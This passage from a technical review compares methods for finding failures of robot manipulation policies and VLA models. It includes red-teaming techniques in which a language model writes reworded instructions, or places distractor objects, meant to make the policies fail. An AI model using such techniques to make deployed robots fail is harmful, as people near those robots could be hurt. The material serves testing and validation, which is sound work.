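| 3 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 4.4 ± 1.2 | −0.4 N | 23% |

Round 1 will probably contain no failures, but the mugs in its worst hundred rollouts are a little slippery or a little too far away, which is enough to move round 2 toward failures. Over the three rounds, which total 3,000 rollouts, the program finds about 236 failures, compared with an average of 0.6 for random sampling. Corso and colleagues report that testers often keep between 1% and 20% of each batch.

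The method goes wrong in several ways:

- With a yes-or-no oracle, round 1 would usually return 1,000 identical passes. There would be no worst hundred to keep, and the search could not start.
- Suppose the policy also fails when the mug stands too close, because the arm's elbow hits the shelf. The kept scenarios then lie on both sides, and a single normal distribution fitted to them has its centre in between, where the policy works. If one side scores worse, the whole batch moves there and the search loses the other. A mixture of several normal distributions can help, provided the tester guesses roughly how many failure regions there are.
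- With many variables and few kept scenarios, the fitted spread is unreliable. It often shrinks too early, and the search then stalls before it reaches a failure.

The rounds also drift towards unlikely scenarios, because scenarios do not score higher for being likely. In the example, the most likely failure has a friction of 0.55 and a mug 5 cm out of place. Round 4 would centre on 0.51 and 5.8 cm, and later rounds would move on to mugs that are greasier and further out of place. Corso and colleagues describe a version for estimating failure rates that prevents this drift by weighting each kept scenario by its importance weight.

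### Bayesian optimisation

Three thousand one-minute rollouts take 50 hours. Bayesian optimisation tries to get by with far fewer by doing more computation between them. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap model of the score, to all the rollouts so far. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score $m(x)$ for any untested scenario and a standard deviation $s(x)$ that grows with distance from the scenarios already tried. One common rule then runs the scenario with the lowest value of

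$$m(x) - \kappa\, s(x)$$

where the tester sets $\kappa$ to control how much the search explores. Suppose $\kappa = 2$ and the program is choosing between two mugs. For a mug with friction 0.65 at 4 cm, close to several earlier rollouts, the surrogate predicts 1.4 ± 0.2 newtons. For one with friction 0.50 at 1 cm, far from anything tried, it predicts 2.0 ± 0.9. The rule gives 1.0 and 0.2, so the program runs the second mug although its predicted score is higher. It adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and chooses again.

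The surrogate can also represent noise, which matters for policies that behave differently each time they run the same scenario. But a standard Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios get similar scores, which is often false in manipulation. Moving a mug by two millimetres can decide whether a finger goes through the handle or hits it. Before the first failure, a surrogate trained on yes-or-no scores predicts much the same value everywhere. Only its uncertainty differs between scenarios, so the program just spreads out its rollouts.

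Gaussian processes also scale poorly to many variables and many samples. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy that keeps a coarse model of the whole space, fits separate local models in promising regions, and moves to a new region when the search stops finding lower scores in the current one. This also helps when there are several failure regions, because an ordinary minimiser tends to keep sampling around the lowest score it has found.

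### Quality-diversity search

An engineer will usually learn more from ten different failures than from 236 drops that all involve a slippery mug placed too far away. Quality-diversity search keeps the highest-scoring failure in each of many categories. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

The tester first divides the possibilities into cells. For the mug, these could combine five bands of friction, five bands of position and four ways for the rollout to end (the mug slips, the mug tips over, the arm hits the shelf, nothing goes wrong), which makes 100 cells. The program then repeats four steps:

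1. Pick a stored scenario at random and change it slightly.
2. Run the rollout and find the cell it belongs to.
3. If the cell is empty, store the new scenario there.
4. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever scenario has the lower robustness value.

One of the cells for friction between 0.5 and 0.6 and position between 4 and 6 cm might hold a near miss with friction 0.58 at 4.5 cm, which scores 0.55. A small change gives friction 0.53 at 5.2 cm, which scores −0.3. If the mug slips, the new scenario goes into the "slips" cell for the same bands and stays there until the program finds a worse one. A thousand more slips in those bands would still fill only that cell, so repeats of the same failure do not count as different failures.

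The search can follow several failure regions at once, and it can keep filling other cells while the "tips over" cell is empty. It needs more rollouts, though, because the program also has to explore cells in which the policy works well. Ten variables with five bands each would make almost ten million cells, so the tester has to choose two or three variables that matter, and the search will miss distinctions that nobody thought to include. If the policy's actions are partly random, a scenario that failed once by bad luck can hold its cell for the rest of the search unless the program reruns it. With a yes-or-no oracle, the program can still fill cells, but it can't tell a near miss from a safe rollout when it chooses what to keep.

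### Adaptive stress testing

The methods above usually fix the whole scenario before the rollout starts. Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances one time step at a time while the policy runs. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions in sequence. At each step an adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a push on the arm, the simulator and the robot's policy respond, and the adversary receives a reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the adversary to collect as much reward as possible. Leaving out optional hints, and with consistent signs, the reward at each step is

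$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot has failed} \\ -\alpha & \text{if time has run out without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $\alpha$ is a large penalty. Logarithms of probabilities are at most zero, and the less likely the disturbance, the more it costs. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total for a rollout that ends in failure is the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence of disturbances. If $\alpha$ is larger than any plausible sum of these costs, every failing sequence beats every harmless one, and the best failing sequence is the most likely.

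Suppose someone may bump the arm at each of three time steps. The probabilities are 0.98 for no bump, 0.019 for a light nudge and 0.001 for a hard shove, and $\alpha$ is 1,000.

| Disturbances | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | The mug stays in the grip | about −1,000 |
| One hard shove | The mug falls | −6.9 |
| Two light nudges | The mug falls | −7.9 |
| Three hard shoves | The mug flies across the room | −20.7 |

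Adaptive stress testing would return the single shove. A search that only minimised the robustness value might well return the three shoves, since they cause the largest violation, although they would happen once in a billion rollouts. If light nudges were twice as common, two of them would be more likely than one shove, and adaptive stress testing would return them instead.

As written, the reward gives all harmless rollouts about −1,000, so testers add a hint to guide the search. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) simulated an automated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. If the two did not collide, the penalty grew with the distance between them at the end, so the adversary first learned to bring the pedestrian near the car. Instead of using the log-probability, they penalized each disturbance by its distance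 from the average disturbance, scaled by how much disturbances normally vary.

The adversary controlled six numbers per step (the pedestrian's movement and the sensor noise) for up to 50 steps. A method that searched over whole scenarios would have to optimise up to 300 numbers, whereas the adversary is one neural network applied at every step. Earlier versions needed a new adversary for each starting condition. Koren and Kochenderfer drew the starting positions and speeds at random during training and gave them to the network as inputs, so one adversary could cover the whole range.

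A simulator may also not expose its internal variables. In tests of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, the adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, and the simulator used them to generate the sensor noise and pilot behaviour. This works with almost any simulator, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated results, so the adversary can't improve a failure by changing a seed slightly.

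Adaptive stress testing requires many rollouts. Each training update of the crosswalk adversary used at least 1,000, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. The adversary also has to control everything random in the simulation. Policies that generate actions from random noise break this condition unless the tester fixes the noise or lets the adversary choose it. Koren and colleagues add that the method needs accurate models of everything else in the scene and can get stuck on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

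Reinforcement learning searches tend to find the same failures repeatedly and cover the rest poorly, according to Beard and Baheri (2022) in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*. Once their program has converged on a sequence of actions, it finds the step at which the best action is furthest ahead of the second best and lowers the reward there. After enough reductions, a different sequence offers a higher reward. The program also switches between fast, crude simulators and a slow, accurate one, and finally uses the accurate one to check the failures it has found. They tested it on a four-by-four grid in which the adversary tried to intercept a simple opponent, so it is unclear how well it would work on a robot.

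### How the tools compare on standard problems

Researchers who build falsification tools compare them each year in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on models that include the car with automatic transmission, a line of five cars, a fuel controller, an F-16 that must not hit the ground, and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Teams ran their own experiments and submitted the inputs that caused failures, which Khandait checked independently where the validation software allowed it.

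The table shows results for four requirements for the automatic transmission, from the part of the competition that prescribes the form of the inputs. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten and the average number of simulations in those trials.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
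| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (14) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| Fourth gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |

Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of the 29 requirements in this part of the competition, so about half the problems are too easy to show the benefit of a guided search. For the speed limit, it found no violation in 15,000 simulations. By the rule of three, violations therefore fill less than about 0.02% of that input space, and a guided search is useful there. No tool found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner.

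The GLLMPro tool gives GPT-5 the requirement, the signal names and the earlier scores, and uses it to propose inputs. In every trial, it found an input that broke the speed limit on the first simulation, presumably because language models associate full throttle with high speed. On the gear requirement, where no such shortcut is obvious, it needed over three times as many simulations as random sampling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool and report that it needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP specifications. These benchmarks have been public for years, so the models' training data may also have included solutions.

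The comparison is uneven in other ways. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser had 1,500 simulations to cover all of a model's requirements, while other tools had 1,500 for each requirement. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered the model, then wrote a separate scoring function for each requirement.

One entry, Part-X, also estimated how much of the input space leads to failure, with 95% confidence bounds. For the requirement that second gear holds for 2.5 seconds, it reported an upper bound of zero, although it had found failures in all ten trials and random sampling found one about every 74 simulations. For one requirement on the line of cars, the upper bound was again zero, while CRLFal and another tool, ForeSee, each found failures in eight trials out of ten. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse these bounds in depth, but given these results, an upper bound of zero from Part-X is not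 evidence of safety.

The benchmarks leave out most of what makes it hard to search for robot failures. Their inputs are a handful of numbers or signals (the F-16 problem has three starting angles), and every requirement is an exact formula over quantities that the simulator records. None of them involves camera images, written instructions or a gripper touching an object. The competition gives no probabilities for the inputs, so its results can't show which tool finds likely failures. It also counts only the first failure in each trial, so a tool that finds the same failure ten times scores as well as one that finds ten different failures. The budget is also large for robot testing, since 1,500 one-minute rollouts would take 25 hours for one trial on one requirement.

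## Searching over objects, layouts and physical parameters in manipulation

A search for failures of an arm policy can vary which object is on the table, where it lies and how slippery it is. Published searches differ mainly in how much the results of earlier rollouts influence the choice of the next one, and the simplest uses no feedback.

### Random scenes that make sense

Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it large numbers of randomly generated inputs. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied fuzzing to VLAs. It assembles simulated scenes from ten settings: the type, position and orientation of the task objects, the type, position and orientation of stray objects, the number of stray objects, the brightness of the light, and the position and orientation of the camera.

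Some randomly generated scenes pose impossible tasks, such as putting an apple inside a drinks can, and failing at them doesn't reveal a fault in the policy. The team listed the impossible pairs of objects by hand, and the program discards any scene that contains one. It also keeps objects at least 15 cm apart, so that no task is complete before the robot moves. A hand-made list was practical because most of the tests used only 18 objects, which form 306 ordered pairs, whereas the 500 objects in a home would form about 250,000.

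Wang and colleagues ran seven policies (three versions of Google's RT-1, the related RT-1-X, two sizes of Octo, and OpenVLA) in 1,000 random scenes for each of four tasks. On average, the policies picked up the right object in 13% of scenes, moved one object near another in 6%, and put one object on or into another in about 1%. The best policy, the most fully trained RT-1, picked up the right object in 34% of scenes. With four stray objects on the table, the average pick-up rate fell from 17% to 8%. With objects absent from the training data, it fell from 13% to 3%.

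The team also reran each scene from the 1,434 successful rollouts three more times with one thing changed. When they multiplied the brightness by a random factor between 1/20 and 20, 61% of the reruns succeeded. When they moved the camera by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 5 degrees, which an accidental bump could easily do, only 34% succeeded.

These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the changes, because they are measured against a first run that succeeded rather than a second run of the unchanged scene. Octo, like some other VLAs, starts from random noise, so it may fail an unchanged scene that it passed earlier. The smaller Octo succeeded in only 1.5% of the "move near" scenes, and many of those successes may have been luck.

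When the lighting changed, OpenVLA lost about two thirds of its successes at picking up objects, but it succeeded again in all 474 reruns from the other three tasks. One possible explanation is that the brightness setting had no effect in those tasks, in which case Octo's losses there would be due to chance.

To show that they had generated enough scenes, Wang and colleagues measured "trajectory coverage", the share of the table's area in which they had placed a target object. Ten scenes covered about 10% of the table, 100 scenes about 64%, and 1,000 scenes all of it. Placing each object at random in one of 100 equal squares would give about 10%, 63% and 100%. The measure therefore shows that the program scattered objects over the table, and the result would be the same for any policy, good or bad.

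*VLATest* does not compare its random placement with another search method. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing random placement with a guided search, since the full study took more than 580 GPU hours.

### Predicting which scenes will fail

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) added that guidance. Its scenes varied much less than those of Wang and colleagues, differing only in which of seven objects lay on the table and in that object's position and orientation. The only task was to pick the object up. *FATE-VLA* chose each new scene using a surrogate model, either a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions about the scene, or a random forest, which averages the predictions of 150 such trees.

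Their program generates a batch of candidate scenes and has two main ways of choosing among them. The first sorts the candidates by their distance from the nearest scene already run, farthest first, and runs the first candidate that the surrogate expects to fail. The second gives every candidate a score,

$$\alpha\, p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\, d$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the random forest's estimate of the probability of failure and $d$ is the distance from the nearest earlier scene, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ grows with the share of the budget already spent, up to 0.85.

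Suppose one candidate is a spoon close to several earlier failures, with $p_{\text{fail}} = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, and another is a sponge in an untested corner, with $p_{\text{fail}} = 0.5$ and $d = 0.7$. Halfway through the search, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the spoon scores 0.50 and the sponge 0.60, and the program tests the sponge. Near the end, $\alpha$ is 0.85, so the spoon scores 0.78 and the sponge 0.53, and the program tests the spoon.

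Kanwal and colleagues gave each search 200 rollouts and repeated each search ten times. They compared their methods with random testing and with a method that spreads scenes out but uses no surrogate. The table gives the median share of rollouts that failed.

| Policy | Random | Spread out, no surrogate | Best method with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
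| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

The abstract reports "up to +29.7%" more failures. This figure is in percentage points, because GR00T-N1.6 failed in 35.6% of rollouts under random testing and 65.3% under guided search. In 200 rollouts, the guided search found about 131 failures and random testing about 71, which is 83% more. The abstract also describes the result as a drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate fell because the guided search chose harder scenes, not because the policy got worse.

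Spreading the scenes out gained almost nothing over random testing, so nearly all of the improvement came from the surrogate. With OpenVLA, there was little room to improve on random testing because the policy failed almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues similarly found that it failed 94% of the time in random scenes on the same task.

None of this shows that the method would find rare failures. Until the program finds a first failure, it can't train its surrogate and only spreads scenes out, as with Bayesian optimisation on yes-or-no scores. If a policy fails once in 10,000 scenes, the chance of finding a failure in 200 rollouts is about 2%. The other 98% of searches would end without a surrogate, having only spread scenes out, which did no better than random testing.

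In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) avoided running the robot during the search. They first collected rollouts of a policy under variations such as a red table or dim light, and labelled each as a success or a failure. They then used these rollouts to train a network that turns a camera image and a short description into a vector of 512 numbers. Training moves the vectors of rollouts with the same outcome closer together and those of rollouts with different outcomes further apart.

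A reinforcement learning agent then moves through this space of numbers. After each move, the program finds the nearest recorded rollout and uses its outcome. The agent earns a reward if that rollout failed, but the reward is smaller if the rollout is far away. It is penalized for returning to the same point repeatedly. The method then ranks variations, including ones nobody has run, by how likely they are to make the policy fail.

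This means the search needs very few resources, but every "failure" it finds is a guess based on old rollouts. If no recorded rollout involves anything like a wet mug, the agent has no information about wet mugs. The method is therefore closer to a surrogate model than to a search, and a tester still has to run the top-ranked variations to see whether the policy fails on them.

*RoboMD* claims in its abstract to find up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities than vision-language models, but its experiments with those models measured ranking accuracy instead. Sagar and colleagues assembled 500 pairs of one successful and one failed rollout and counted how often each method ranked the two correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. Their agent averaged 81% over three tasks. GPT-4o averaged 54% when the prompt included five examples, and the other vision-language models scored below 50%.

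The vision-language models are a weak baseline because they scored worse than a coin toss and had seen few or no rollouts of the policy. The first-stage network would be harder to beat, since its training already includes predicting success or failure. The score of Sagar and colleagues' method also depended heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm, and two alternatives to the one they chose averaged 75% and 52%.

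The agent's accuracy on variations left out of training was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task. Sagar and colleagues also tested whether it could rank a few variations correctly. On a physical arm, it correctly ranked four objects, including one it had not encountered before. In simulation, it had to rank three variations, but two were equally bad, so a random order would have been correct one time in three.

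### Mapping the boundary between success and failure

Besides collecting failures, a tester may want to know where a robot stops working. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tried to map that boundary for a pick-and-place task. Kim developed the tool and is the paper's only author, so its results have had less scrutiny than most of the results above. The controller tested in this part of the paper was a hand-written script, not a learned policy.

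Kim varied eight parameters:

- the friction of the object
- its mass, from 50 grams to 2 kilograms
- how far its centre of mass lies from its middle
- its size
- its shape
- its placement on the table
- the number of obstacles
- the error in the arm's joint positions

The first stage spread 20,000 runs over the parameters, half with a Franka arm and half with a UR5e. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and samples once from each slice. The UR5e runs varied only five parameters. The Franka arm succeeded in 33% of its runs and the UR5e in 74%.

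For the second stage, Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins, kept the bins in which the Franka arm had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, and ran another 10,000 Franka rollouts inside those ranges. This is sensible because runs in a region where everything fails or everything works add little information. Only 31% of the new runs landed in the boundary zone. Kim calls this a moderate improvement, but it is lower than the roughly 40% Kim expected from sampling the same ranges evenly.

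Kim then fitted a model that predicts failure from the parameters and measured it by its AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.754 with the first-stage Franka data and 0.780 with both stages. That is a small gain for doubling the number of Franka runs, and the paper doesn't show that the boundary sampling caused it. The fair comparison is with 20,000 evenly spread Franka runs, for which Kim gives 0.754, the same figure as for 10,000. The third alternative, sampling only near the boundary, has an "estimated" AUC of 0.760.

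The most useful product is a formula for the friction at which the Franka arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

An engineer can use such a curve to find the minimum friction coefficient for an object of a given mass. A 100-gram object needs about 0.43 and a 1-kilogram object about 0.82. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the 1-kilogram object, which doesn't fit the formula. Above 1.4 kilograms, the required coefficient exceeds 1.2, the highest value tested.

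Kim recommends that factories keep friction above 0.49 and object mass below 0.94 kilograms. But the fitted model predicts only 35% success for a 0.9-kilogram object with a friction of 0.5, which meets both conditions. Two separate limits can't describe the model's 50% success boundary, because the friction needed to reach it depends on the object's mass. Even 50% is far below the 92% success rate that *ROBOGATE* requires before deployment.

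The campaign took less than 14 hours on one graphics card, largely because a scripted controller is quick to run. Wang and colleagues' rollouts averaged about 20 seconds each, and at that speed 30,000 rollouts of a VLA would take about a week.

### When every scenario fails

Kim also tested seven VLAs in 68 hand-specified scenarios: 20 ordinary ones, 15 edge cases, 10 meant to be adversarial, and 23 with randomised lighting, colours, positions or cameras. The VLAs were π0, OpenVLA, SmolVLA, two versions of GR00T-N1.6 and two sizes of Octo. None completed any scenario, while the scripted controller completed all 68.

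One of the GR00T-N1.6 versions had succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts on LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in the MuJoCo simulator, while Kim's scenarios run in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Kim calls the difference a cross-simulator gap and takes it as proof that benchmark scores do not predict how a policy will perform in a factory.

The conclusion may be right, but this test is poor evidence for it, because much more than the simulator changed. In explaining the gap, Kim mentions different objects, tables and camera placements, but elsewhere writes that the environment and camera were held fixed. Some details of the set-up could also have caused total failure by themselves. Kim multiplied the position outputs of all seven models by the same 2 cm and the rotations by the same 0.05 radians, though models differ in how they encode movements. The GR00T version was trained on two cameras, one at the front and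 one on the wrist, but Kim describes only one in the simulator. SmolVLA hit something in 66 of the 68 scenarios, which Kim suspects was due to a mismatch in the scale of its actions.

The scripted controller's success in the scenes used to test the VLAs shows that those scenes can be solved, but it does not support Kim's argument that the pipeline must work. A script of this kind normally takes the object's position from the simulator and does not depend on camera images or on the conversion of a model's outputs, so the VLAs may still have received the wrong images or had their actions carried out incorrectly.

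A tester could separate these explanations by first rebuilding a LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim and replaying the recorded movements of a successful rollout. If the replay fails, the physics or the action scaling is at fault. If it succeeds, the tester can run the policy in the rebuilt scene, then change the camera, the rendering and the objects one at a time until the policy fails.

Whatever the cause, a test that every policy fails cannot show where failures begin. Standard lighting appears exactly as hard as a transparent object, and a surrogate model would have no successes to learn from. The scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, including the adversarial ones, so they were too easy to locate its failure boundary. Yet the same kind of controller failed two thirds of the evenly spread runs on the same arm.

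The paper still ranks the seven VLAs, using a "confidence score" out of 100. The GR00T version trained on LIBERO gets 49, but 25 of those points are for having no collisions, which a robot that never moved would also earn.

### How the measure decides which search looks best

Most of these studies judge a search by its failure rate, the share of its rollouts that fail. With a fixed budget this is the same as counting failures, repeats included. Kanwal and colleagues therefore added two measures of variety. One is the share of positions on the table covered by failing rollouts, and the other is the share of the seven objects that failed at least once. These are the results for GR00T-N1.6:

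| Method | Failure rate | Positions covered by failures | Objects that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Spread out, no surrogate | 36.5% | 79.9% | 95.8% |
| Spread out, with decision tree | 64.8% | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| Sorted, decision tree | 62.8% | 81.6% | 92.9% |
| Sorted, random forest | 65.3% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Weighted, random forest | 62.8% | 82.5% | 97.1% |

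The sorted random forest finds the most failures and covers the most positions, but it covers the fewest objects. In a typical search it found no failure for one of the seven objects, presumably because it used its rollouts on objects for which it already predicted failure. Random testing covered more objects than three of the four guided methods. The weighted version is a better choice for an engineer who wants to know which objects the robot cannot handle, because it finds a failure for nearly every object, although its failure rate is 2.5 points lower than the sorted version's.

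The ranking also changes with the policy. For π0, the weighted version has the highest failure rate, at 73.7%, but its failures cover 72.7% of the table, barely more than the 72.1% for random testing, while those of the sorted random forest cover 77.4%. For EO-1, the sorted random forest has the highest failure rate and the sorted decision tree covers the most positions. Kanwal and colleagues recommend the weighted version as the most consistent, which is a reasonable reading of the tables. With only seven objects, though, the last column is a very coarse measure of variety.

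Random testing covered about 86% of positions with GR00T-N1.6 but 67% with OpenVLA, although it drew scenes the same way for both. Position coverage must therefore depend partly on what the policy does, so testers should not compare it between policies.

The second stage of *ROBOGATE*, which used boundary sampling, produced 3,615 failures in 10,000 Franka runs, far fewer than the 6,668 that evenly spread sampling had produced. However, the risk model's AUC was slightly higher with boundary sampling. The better measure depends on what the rollouts are for, since a tester who wants failures to retrain on needs different rollouts from one who wants to set operating limits.

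Sagar and colleagues measured the breadth of a search by its entropy, which is high when the search spreads its choices evenly over the available variations. They preferred the reinforcement learning algorithm with the highest entropy over 21 variations in colour, size and lighting. But choosing among the 21 at random would give higher entropy than any of the algorithms did, so entropy is useful only alongside a measure of failures found.

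Kim sorted the Franka arm's failures into four kinds: running out of time (38%), dropping the object (27%), collisions (20%) and closing the gripper on nothing (15%). Running out of time was the most common failure at low friction, which Kim attributes to repeated slipping, while collisions were the most common at high friction. A search limited to slippery objects would have found few of the collisions.

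The UR5e, which has a suction gripper, produced 2,568 failures in the first stage, all of them missed grasps. This is partly an artefact of the simulator, which fixes the object rigidly to the gripper as soon as they touch, so the arm cannot drop it.

None of these measures shows how many kinds of failure a search missed, since nobody knows the full list for a real policy. A tester could find out by planting faults of different rarity in a good policy, such as opening the gripper whenever a yellow mug stands in dim light near the table's edge, and counting how many rollouts each search needs to find each one. This would also show how the methods perform when failures are rare, which the comparisons in *FATE-VLA* cannot do because every policy there failed more than a third of the time under random testing.

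## Language models that write instructions and scenes for tests

A search over friction, positions and lighting can find only failures that involve the variables a tester has listed. A language model can propose changes the tester didn't list, such as a new wording of the request for a mug or a shelf still crowded after a dinner party. It can also roughly judge which scenes are plausible, so it can usually do without a hand-written list of impossible object pairs like the one Wang and colleagues needed.

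Searches that ignore plausibility waste most of their rollouts. In one experiment in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled object positions, camera, light and colours uniformly from their whole valid ranges and ran each policy four times per scene. Out of about 800 scenes per policy, π0-FAST had no scenes with both successes and failures, OpenVLA-OFT had 29 and π0.5 had 179, largely because the policies failed all four rollouts in so many of the other scenes.

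### Rewording the instruction

The instruction is the easiest thing for a language model to change, since the scene can stay as it is. Some VLAs react strongly to small changes in wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) had a language model propose instructions that differed by a single edit and ran them in simulation. π0.5 turned on a stove in all 50 rollouts when told to "switch on the stove", but in only one of 50 when told to "switch on the hot plate". Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi", an edit few testers would have thought to try, raised the success rate of an older policy, π0, by 44 points. Training data may be part of the reason, since Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues found little variety in the instructions of several widely used VLA datasets they audited in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*.

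Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, automated the search for instructions that fail. For each task, their program repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "turn off light". The prompt asks for instructions that describe the task correctly, resemble what users would say, and are hard for the robot.
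2. GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions, and the program keeps the most varied set.
3. The policy tries each instruction from many starting layouts, and a task predicate judges the rollouts.
4. The program adds the instructions that caused failures to the prompt as examples, and GPT-4o writes new sets.

(The paper's formula for variety gives higher values to sets of similar sentences, which is probably a misprint.)

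3D-Diffuser is a policy trained on demonstrations from two simulated benchmarks, CALVIN and RLBench. On CALVIN, its success rate fell from about 90% with the benchmark's own instructions to 53% with the generated ones. When GPT-4o only rephrased the original instructions, the rate was 67%. The search prompt doesn't include the original instructions, which may explain why the instructions it produced strayed further from the training data. On RLBench, success fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can in another simulator fell from 76% to 31%. In one safety test, 3D-Diffuser knocked an object off the table when told to rotate a block by 10 degrees and keep it in place.

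The method relies on the prompt alone to keep these instructions feasible, and some of them are doubtful. In RLBench's jar task, an original instruction tells the robot to put the lid on the white jar, while the generated one mentions only "the jar lid". If the scene contains a second jar, the robot can't know which one to close, so part of the fall to 3% may be due to missing information. In CALVIN, one instruction for turning off the LED is "Find the light source and suppress its glow", but turning off a light bulb is a separate task in the same benchmark. The list of instructions with the lowest success rates also pairs the task of pushing a block into a drawer with an instruction to open the drawer. The paper's discussion quotes that instruction under the drawer-opening task, so the table may be wrong.

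Searching over wording also depends on the policy using the words. Watts and Cui found that deliberately convoluted instructions cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks included in its fine-tuning. On other tasks, success fell only from 52% to 48%. Watts and Cui think this drop was small because the policy makes little use of the instruction, not because it is robust to wording. They cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which policies did equally well with nonsensical instructions because they repeated a memorised movement. Before searching over wording, it is therefore worth giving the policy an instruction for a different task in the same scene. If it carries out the original task anyway, the tester will learn very little from the search.

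### Covering more kinds of wording

A model that receives its own past successes as examples tends to write more of the same. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, addressed this with Q-DIG, which combines GPT-4o with quality-diversity search. Its archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording. Five of the styles come from Karnik and colleagues' analysis of failures:

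- instructions broken into steps
- rare words
- phrases from a person's point of view ("pull it towards yourself")
- adverbs such as "gently"
- unnecessary actions

Srikanth and colleagues added three more styles after examining instructions that had caused failures. GPT-4o writes instructions aimed at particular styles, and a second call to the model classifies each one by style. The program then keeps the best-scoring instruction in each cell.

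Srikanth and colleagues call this score failure variance, and it is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. Their published values fit $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the success rate. An instruction that works in 5 of 10 rollouts scores 1.00, and one that works in 3 scores 0.84. One that always fails scores 0, which steers the search away from impossible instructions.

On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, Q-DIG filled 97% of the cells on average, compared with 33% for Embodied Red Teaming and 36% for simple rephrasing by GPT-4o. The test favoured Q-DIG because only Q-DIG targets those eight styles. All three methods scored almost the same on a measure of how much the words differ.

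Srikanth and colleagues then fine-tuned three VLAs on demonstrations relabelled with the generated instructions. They used eight new instructions per task and held back two. The table gives the average success rate over seven instructions per task, the original and two held-back ones from each method.

| Policy | Before fine-tuning | With rephrased instructions | With Embodied Red Teaming | With Q-DIG |
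|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Training on varied wording usually helped, but the results do not clearly show that Q-DIG's wording helped most. It was clearly best only for GR00T N1.6, and that policy's success on the original instructions fell from 77% to 65%. In a second simulator, with OpenVLA-OFT, plain rephrasings did best, at 60.5%, compared with 52.2% for Q-DIG and 37.0% before fine-tuning. The results probably depend more on having varied instructions than on how the model searched for them.

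### Adding objects and generating whole scenes

People often leave things on tables where a robot will work. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding one object to LIBERO scenes while keeping the instruction the same. Its program records where the gripper travels, grasps and moves back and forth in normal rollouts, then puts the new object in one of those places. If the intended accident does not happen, the program moves the object towards the point where the gripper came closest to it or, for accidents that involve grasping the wrong thing, towards the place where the gripper closed. It then runs the policy again, up to ten times.

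Suppose a wine glass stands 10 cm from the gripper's path and the program moves the glass in steps of 4 cm. If a step would make the glass overlap a plate, the program halves the step to 2 cm and checks again. The program uses geometry to place the glass, so this search needs no language model.

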